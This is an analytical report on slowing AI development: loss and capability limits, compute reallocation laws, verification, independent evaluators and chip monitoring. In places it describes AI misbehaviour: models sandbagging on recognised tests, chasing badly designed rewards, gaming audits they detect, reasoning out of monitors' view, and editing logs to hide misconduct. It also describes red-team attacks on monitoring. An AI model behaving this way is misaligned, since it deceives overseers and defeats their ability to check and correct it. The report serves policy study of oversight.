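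His main objection is that developers measure the loss before reinforcement learning, so it does not reflect whatever that stage adds. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's index. Losses are not comparable between the two companies' models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
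| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, largely because of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

The objection is weaker for Anthropic's latest models. Across seven models from 2026, both released and unreleased, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 while the index rose from 169.9 to 186.3, and only one model broke the pattern. Within one company, then, loss has recently been a good guide to capability. But Anthropic wasn't trying to stay above a loss limit when it trained those models, and a company with that aim might put more effort into reinforcement learning.

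Kaplan also points out that a developer might make its pretraining loss look worse than it is. It could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, or letting the format of its training data drift away from the format of the test. Customers don't choose a model for its pretraining loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. A developer that wanted to look weaker on a capability index would have to make its product worse or lie about it.

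This comparison is fair for models on sale but weaker for the internal models that matter most to the loop, because a company can train an internal model to do badly on tests it recognises but not on other work. The AI Futures Project raises this possibility and thinks auditors could probably detect such training by fine-tuning the model on research tasks and by having AI search the company's work for signs of it.

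Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining alone could make models less safe by pushing companies towards small models with very intense reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase its score. He cites an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the same training after pretraining. The misalignment score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

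Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, with good reason. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, and a model that recognises an audit can get a low misalignment score without being better aligned. Evidence also supports OpenAI's opposite worry: as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. Kaplan accepts this, but expects the monitoring models to improve as well. Neither company has shown that its preferred kind of progress is safer.

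He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training. He would also test whether a model can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up research and how involved people remain. External evaluators working inside the company would test unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring to get at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

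Several measures are harder to game than one, but they will sometimes disagree, and Kaplan's list needs a rule for when they do. The cautious rule would be to act as soon as any measure reaches its limit. Training compute illustrates the problem with relying on a single proxy. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵.

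### Pacing by law in the United States

A government can bind companies that would never agree voluntarily to slow down or pause. The AI Futures Project has drafted four proposals for how the United States could do this, listed roughly in order of how much preparation they need. It wrote them in about a week and calls them tentative.

The simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models. One way to enforce it is to require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which leaves no compute for training but keeps revenue coming in. The group sees this as a stopgap. Companies could stockpile training data before the ban began, and people could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

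A longer-lasting version would reserve perhaps 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of everything they called safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that passed off capabilities research as safety work would then be funding research its competitors could use. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group would therefore start with about 5% of compute for safety research and adjust the rules before raising that share.

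The group assumes that the published safety work would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute. If a company now spends half its compute on capabilities research, the rule would cut that compute to a fifth of its current level. If labour stays the same and compute and labour have equal weight, research effort would fall to about a third of its current level where the two are poor substitutes (σ = 0.5), and to about half where they are good ones (σ = 2). The real fall would be larger, because AI agents do some of the labour and also run on compute.

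Another option is to bar companies from using a model to conduct or assist AI research until at least nine months after it finishes training. This resembles Anthropic's 14-day wait but would last about 20 times as long. The public would usually get each model before the company could use it to build the next one, and a model with hidden aims would have to wait before it could influence its successor. The more AI was accelerating research, the more the rule would slow it. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research should therefore object to the rule less, since they would expect it to slow research only slightly.

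The most ambitious option regulates risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the law would set a ceiling of, for example, 1% a month. The group illustrates this with a full-speed transition lasting 18 months and carrying a 75% risk, which the rule might reduce to about 40%. Three companies at 1% a month for 18 months would add up to

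1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

If the rule slowed the transition to 30 months, the same ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60%. A monthly ceiling therefore has to fall as the transition gets longer, or a slower transition could be hardly safer than a fast one.

The group admits that 1% is an enormous risk by the standards of any other industry. American aviation rules aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. A risk ceiling rewards a company for choosing safer methods, not just for being slow. But a risk estimate is harder to check than a share of compute, and a government could use such an estimate to punish a company it disliked.

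### An international agreement

In the same group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, countries agree to pace AI development before there is any serious domestic regulation. The group now thinks starting with national rules may be more practical. It estimates that the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing down alone, while an agreement that includes China could gain years and possibly decades.

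The plan would make all AI research public, so that everyone could see what the others were doing and nobody would gain much by racing. It would be strange for one country to do this alone, because its rivals would get its methods without giving anything in return. The extra time also creates problems, because the agreement has to last and cover undeclared chips, and unused computing capacity builds up while it holds. If the two countries had to act without preparation, they might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a while.

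| Option | Trigger | What it limits | What lifts the limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company: Anthropic's delay | The company wants better security and alignment | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, with a start planned for January | The company |
| Conditional: Anthropic's June statement | Other frontier developers verifiably slow or pause | Frontier development | Not specified | Not specified |
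| Shared limit: Pachocki | A model reaches an agreed loss | Development beyond that loss | A milestone in monitoring | Developers together |
| National law: AI Futures Project | AI able to automate all coding, or earlier | Research compute, the models used for research, or risk | Measured capability or assessed risk | The government, with outside auditors |
| International: *Plan A* | Agreement between governments | Capabilities in every participating country | Terms that governments set jointly | Governments |

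### Whether rivals would catch up

The most common objection to every option except the last is that somebody else will carry on developing AI. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up". The objection is serious, but how serious depends on how fast rivals would move without a leader to follow.

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models and methods. These estimates imply that China alone would progress at one-third to two-thirds of the present American pace. American companies could therefore slow to about two-thirds of their present pace and keep the lead even if the high estimate is right. Slowing to one-third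 would preserve the lead only if the low estimate is right. Chinese companies could narrow the gap further by copying American work, but copying alone can't put them ahead.

The calculation fails if China's own research accelerates or if American companies overestimate their lead. It also leaves out theft. If China can steal a model as soon as an American company has trained it, racing ahead gives both countries the dangerous model at the same time, and slowing down to improve security might lengthen the lead. This argument for pacing depends on how much companies improve their security in the extra time.

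### Who gains from a limit

A company can propose a limit that benefits it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. He objects to the industry regulating itself, with the company that is winning the race setting the pace for everyone, but he does not object to slowing down. He points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and describing a potential market of $30 trillion.

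Who benefits from a limit depends on its design. A limit on capability lets other companies catch up with the leader, while a limit on the rate of improvement keeps the leader in front. Pachocki's loss limit is of the first kind, so it would be a poor way for a leader to protect its position. A 60-day wait before using a new model in research is closer to the second. A rule that reserves 70% of compute for outside customers would be easy for a company with millions of customers to meet and impossible for a new laboratory with none. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but they would need to base the exemption on capability as well as size, or it would cover a small company with a very capable model.

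Karpf's argument supports giving the decision to a public authority, but it isn't a case for having no limit, because companies racing without one are also regulating themselves.

### What a delay would cost

Some opponents think that slowing down would kill people. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths. Amodei, who wants to slow down, shares this concern. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

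A rough calculation helps to show where the two sides differ. Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next N years, and that a pause of T years delays them all by T but reduces the probability of losing them altogether by d. The pause is worthwhile if

d > T / N

A one-year pause is worthwhile to someone who considers only the next 50 years if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. If they consider the next 500 years, the threshold falls to a fifth of a point. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1% and cares mainly about people now alive should therefore oppose a one-year pause, while the AI Futures Project's illustrative reduction of 35 points would be far more than enough to justify one. People disagree mostly about how large the risk is and how much of it a pause would remove. A pause would also deprive people of less if companies kept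 selling their existing models, as several of the proposals would require.

Pachocki's reason for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that the world needs them for defence. That argument is harder to answer with arithmetic. If a careless developer is about to build a dangerous system, delaying the best defensive models could do more harm than delaying new medicines. It is weaker while the careful developers are in the lead.

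### Whether a pause would end in a jump

Progress can build up during a pause and arrive all at once when it ends. Suppose that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year. If companies stop training for 12 months but keep buying chips and improving their algorithms, the first model afterwards could use nine times the effective compute of the last one. Progress would be no slower on average, but it would come in one large step where there might have been several small ones, so people would have less chance to learn along the way. If the pause also stopped algorithmic research, effective compute would only triple.

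The AI Futures Project worries most about a sudden jump under a long international agreement, because unused chips could feed a very fast acceleration if the agreement collapsed. *Plan A* proposes guarding against this with a threat it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", which is not a reassuring safeguard. A gentler remedy is to lift the limit in stages. Four increases of about 1.7× would cover the same ninefold gain, with time for testing between them. The risk of a jump is therefore a good argument against pausing only the final training run or ending a pause all at once, but a weaker argument against slowing all the research that leads up to the run.

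### What the time would buy

The case for slowing down is that safety work takes time and may not speed up as much as the rest of AI development. If safety work falls about six weeks behind with each new model, as in the earlier example, the company needs a new six-week delay for each model to close the gap.

Pausing also makes it easier to correct a mistake. A government that finds the danger was small can let companies resume, having lost some time, but it may not be able to undo the result of carrying on if the danger was large. The value of being able to change course depends on how much people learn during the pause. If nobody improves monitoring, tests a safety method or secures the model weights, they will face the same choice a year later, when more chips will be available for AI development.

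A pause can come too early. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable late in the process, when more capable models can help with safety research and haste is most dangerous. A constant cut in research compute mostly adds time earlier, when models are less capable. The nine-month rule seems better because it allows faster progress at first and slows it more later.

Slowing down too late is probably a bigger danger at present than slowing down too early. The group is confident that strict pacing should begin by roughly the point when AI can take over all software engineering, and its members' median dates for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether strict pacing was already a good idea, but all favoured trying out moderate measures immediately. The group's November forecast gives much earlier dates, which considerably strengthens the case for starting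 those measures now. A government that waited for the milestone might spend months arguing about whether companies had reached it, and then need more time to train its auditors.

A 5% safety share, a waiting period longer than 14 days and regular outside measurement of unreleased models would do little harm if the acceleration faded, and would give companies and officials practice for stricter versions. The case for a full pause today is weaker because it depends more on rivals joining and on a high estimate of the immediate risk.

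Even a modest limit needs an agreed way to end. Anthropic's delay has a planned restart in January, a date that is easy to announce but doesn't specify how much safer the model weights have to be by then. Pachocki's milestone ties lifting the limit to the problem that justified it, but this gives developers a reason to declare the problem solved. An outside evaluator with no stake in the answer should decide whether developers have reached the milestone, and should have the power to keep the limit in place if they haven't.

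## Checking that a slowdown is real

An evaluator with the power to keep a limit in place still has to check whether the company is observing it. Anthropic, for example, has announced that it is delaying its next pretraining run from November to January. To confirm the delay, an outsider would need to see the schedule from before the announcement, because the company might not have been able to start until January anyway. They would also have to rule out a similar run under another name and find out how Anthropic used the chips reserved for the run in the meantime. If it used them for more reinforcement learning on its unreleased November model, its best model could keep improving about as fast as before.

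An outsider needs separate evidence about how closed the loop is and how fast development is moving. Records of who chose, carried out and checked each kind of work show how closed the loop is. Evidence of pace includes the dates when staff got each new model, the models' scores on tests that the company didn't choose, and the compute that went into research. Both sets of records have to start before the slowdown to allow a comparison. One can't replace the other, because slowing down can make a company look more automated. For example, when Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work, agents may have ended up doing a larger share of the work in the teams those people left.

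### Anthropic's three measurements

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that developers publish three measurements: the share of AI R&D done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic gave its own values, including that Claude leads 26% of its R&D. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company also described its methods so that other laboratories could use them.

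Anthropic uses "oversight" to mean its ability to watch what agents do on its systems and to intervene. Wheatley says that agents now delegate dozens of tasks to sub-agents, and that AI could come to make decisions as important as the direction of research. A good measure of oversight has to combine the share of agents' actions that a monitor covers with the share of harmful actions it detects among those. If a monitor covers 99% of actions but detects only half of the harmful ones it covers, more than half of the harmful actions go undetected.

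Recognition is harder to measure than coverage because somebody has to attack the monitor. METR's *Updates* list two such attempts. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had run a similar three-week test at OpenAI. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. A coverage figure published without a test like this is hard to interpret. The log of an agent's actions is also poor evidence of what it did if the agent can edit the log. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as critical to security.

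Anthropic reports compute as shares of the total it uses for AI R&D. For the week of 13–20 July, safety work took about 6% and AI-driven R&D about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. That seems right, since chips draw power and appear on invoices, while ideas can't be counted. But one week's shares can be misleading. If a training run that uses 40% of research compute ends, the safety share rises from 6% to 10% without any extra safety work, until something else uses those chips.

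OpenAI wants the government to require disclosure. Its policy statement calls for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", including common measures for tracking progress toward recursive self-improvement. Since OpenAI and Anthropic have defined that term differently, the law would also have to define it. OpenAI adds that if it can't meet certain safety standards without slowing capability growth, it should put the standards first.

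Not all of this information has to be public. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues that no single metric is enough, and that companies could share some metrics only with governments or auditors. This would suit figures that competitors could use, such as total research compute. The public could still see the trend, and an auditor could confirm it.

### Numbers that can move while the pace stays the same

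A company under pressure to slow down could improve most of its published figures without slowing down, and it wouldn't necessarily have to lie.

| Published figure | How it could change at an unchanged pace | Evidence that would reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| AI-led share of R&D | Staff start approving work that they used to leave to agents, or the company regroups its tasks | A fixed list of tasks, and records of how often approvers change anything |
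| Share of agents' actions monitored | The company adds a monitor that rarely recognises harm | Tests with planted misconduct |
| Safety share of compute | Teams relabel capabilities research as safety research | Logs of each job, with the code and data behind it |
| Capabilities share of compute | Total compute grows faster than the share falls | Absolute totals, including rented chips |
| Start of the next pretraining run | Reinforcement learning continues on existing models | Regular capability scores for internal models |
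| Public release dates | The company keeps new models for its own staff | Dates of first internal use |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, gives the most detailed plan for checking compute. Each company would keep a database of every job that runs on its chips, recording the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the user, the model, the data and the purpose. The company would adjust for some chips being more powerful than others, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 66% of compute before a slowdown and 20% during it, when 51% goes to serving customers.

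Capping only the share of compute used for capabilities research would not limit that research for long. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year. If its compute grows at the same rate, 20% of next year's total will equal 80% of this year's, and the company would pass its old level of capabilities research after about ten months. A longer-lasting limit has to cap the absolute amount of compute or lower the share as the total grows.

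Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough, because a real slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think further auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, auditors could tell 66% from 20%. But they couldn't reliably enforce the rule, also from the AI Futures Project, that would leave only 5% for making models more capable, because a company could use 11% and appear to comply.

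The same logs could help verify a waiting period. Each entry records which model did the work, so an auditor could search for any capabilities research by a new model during its first 14 days. This is simpler than deciding what counts as safety research, because one clear violation is enough to show that the waiting period was broken.

### Evaluators inside the company

Someone independent has to confirm that the logs are complete. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff can use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. They have company hardware and office space, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity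 nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

This is an improvement on METR's earlier work at Anthropic. When METR assessed acceleration there, it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems, as Lorica points out, and it relied largely on material that Anthropic chose to supply. An evaluator who can search the systems directly may find something nobody thought to mention. To check a slowdown, the evaluator would need the job logs, the bills for rented compute, the training schedule and its revisions, and the scores of unreleased models. They would also have to stay, because a visit every six months would miss a run that started and finished between visits.

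Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including in how tests can go wrong, and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company. Evaluators also need good security. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator with deep access to several companies would be a very attractive target, so it makes sense for evaluators to work on company hardware and in company offices, even though this makes them more dependent on the company.

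Redaction is harder to solve. In October 2025, METR (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions to an early risk report were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. A year later, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the assessment of acceleration. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

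Disclosing redactions in this way lets readers know that evidence is missing, but they still can't check the conclusion. Honest experts can also disagree about questions like the pace of AI progress, even when they have the same evidence. A second evaluator with access to the redacted evidence would help, particularly if the company had no say in choosing it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should put verification second to producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came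 close to this level of transparency, because a careful reader can interpret it about as well as she can, although METR did not publish its prompts or code.

Her objection is convincing for a claim such as "our models are safe", but much weaker for a promise about pace, which can be as precise as no pretraining run above a stated size before a stated date. An auditor can check such a promise without a settled science of loss of control. METR has published a proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks. Any report on pace would have to come with such information, because a company could keep every promise about speed while its monitoring got worse.

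### What the law requires

Evaluators can stay only as long as the company lets them, unless a law requires the company to keep them. Existing laws mostly cover models that companies release, but a closed loop needs only models that the company uses internally.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that a company places on the EU market. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Act generally doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. If the company plans to sell the model, its duties can start during development. Developers who sign the Act's voluntary code of practice must also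 assess the risk of loss of control and send their reports to the EU's AI Office. The code lists AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI as one source of that risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law does not single out automated R&D or require companies to report how fast their models are improving. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to California's law, takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report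 a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days if the incident poses no imminent danger.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Models used only inside the company | Automated AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | Mostly exempt unless the company also plans to sell the model | Part of the risk assessment under the code |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Published framework and confidential summaries to the state | No separate duty |
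| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California | No separate duty |
| Amodei's June 2026 proposal | Not law | Testing above a compute threshold, but the power to block covers deployment | One of four areas for mandatory testing |

The compute thresholds leave another gap. Kaplan said on 4 December, speaking for Anthropic, that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in both state laws. If algorithms keep getting more efficient, more of the best models will fall below it. A rule about internal use would be more durable if it applied to any model that a frontier company uses heavily in its own research, regardless of training compute.

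The United States has no comparable federal law. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before deploying them. In March 2025, METR had advised the government to measure how far leading developers had automated their R&D, and to consider requiring them to report large training runs. Most of what the public knows about this automation and these training runs still comes from the developers.

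In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and for automated R&D that could accelerate the other three. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. The government could block a model that failed. The proposal would add a compulsory outside test of automated R&D and the power to act on the result, both of which the state laws lack.

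But the power to block concerns deployment. Aircraft endanger people mainly when they fly, whereas a model can speed up the loop without leaving the company. If a government blocked the release of a dangerous model but let its developer keep using it for research, customers would be protected but the loop would continue. Amodei's later proposal of a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model does research would partly close this gap. A law could go further and treat large-scale internal use as deployment. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposes tying limits to the research itself. Once automated R&D passed a risk threshold, policy would encourage companies to move resources to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications.

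International statements have added no duties so far. The signatories of the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but agreed to no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States and China did not sign. In a non-binding request two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

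### What countries could see of each other

Verification between countries is harder because neither side will give the other's staff employee-like access to its best laboratories. Missile silos are comparatively easy to verify because they take a long time to build, stay in one place, are visible from space and have only one use. A training run, by contrast, happens inside a building that may also serve millions of customers on the same chips, and it produces a file that someone can copy.

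A country can hide a run more easily if it uses fewer chips and accepts a longer wait. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 100,000 chips about 29 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and networking, the site needs 140 megawatts, and its substations and cooling equipment are hard to miss in satellite images. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about nine and a half months but needs only 14 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre.

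It would probably be better to monitor the chips themselves. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the memory they need, so governments could count new chips at the factory and require owners to declare where they are. Inspectors could then check a sample. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's own account of the run. If 1% of declared chips had been used in a forbidden run and still held the evidence, inspecting 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The count at the factory matters more than the sample, because inspecting declared chips can't detect undeclared ones and China has a growing chip industry of its own.

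Chip monitoring would miss much of the closed loop. Suppose an agreement bans runs above 10²⁶ operations, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a country could match the result of a 10²⁶-operation run with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The 10,000-chip site would then need only 32 days, and the run would be legal. Agents doing research are also hard to distinguish from agents serving customers, because in both cases a finished model is producing text and code. A better algorithm may fit on a few pages, and inspectors can't detect it by monitoring power use.

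Chip monitoring would still help, because researchers need compute to discover algorithms as well as to use them. A cap on total compute would therefore slow the search too, though how much depends on how easily labour can replace compute. If labour replaces it easily, a monitored country could keep making rapid progress on a small share of its chips. An agreement would therefore have to cover research compute as well as large training runs, and lower its limits as algorithms improved. Governments would also need insiders to report violations, because staff would probably know about a secret research programme long before satellites detected it.

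### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The closest thing to a success is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. They had exchanged lists of missile locations, and inspectors visited the sites to check the lists and watch the destruction. Inspectors could also return at short notice, and the host had to get them to a site within nine hours of learning which one they had chosen.

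The inspectors also had to tell a banned missile from a similar permitted one. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, which had a very similar first stage. The treaty allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live beside the plant and check what came out of the gate, and they could use X-ray equipment to look inside the containers. In AI, inspectors at a data centre would need to tell a customer's job from a research job without reading the customer's data. Nobody has yet shown a way to do this that works at scale between rivals.

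The INF inspectors had two advantages over anyone verifying an AI slowdown. Nine hours' notice was short enough because a missile, unlike a file of model weights, can't leave a site in minutes. The treaty also banned the whole class of missile, so a single one proved a violation. A slowdown is a matter of degree, and two countries could argue for months about whether progress was 1.3 or 1.6 times the permitted rate. A complete halt to large training runs would be much easier to verify than a reduced pace, though it is harder to agree on.

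Time may be the bigger difficulty. Negotiations on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty began in November 1981, broke down for more than a year and took six years in all, even though both sides already knew how to count missiles. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014, and the dispute was still unresolved when the treaty ended in 2019. If automated AI researchers arrive in 2027, as some forecasters expect, negotiators might not even have agreed on definitions by then. But countries could start preparing now, before they agree on a limit, by registering chips, exchanging lists of large data centres and trying out inspections at a few volunteer sites. All of these would take longer to set up in a crisis.
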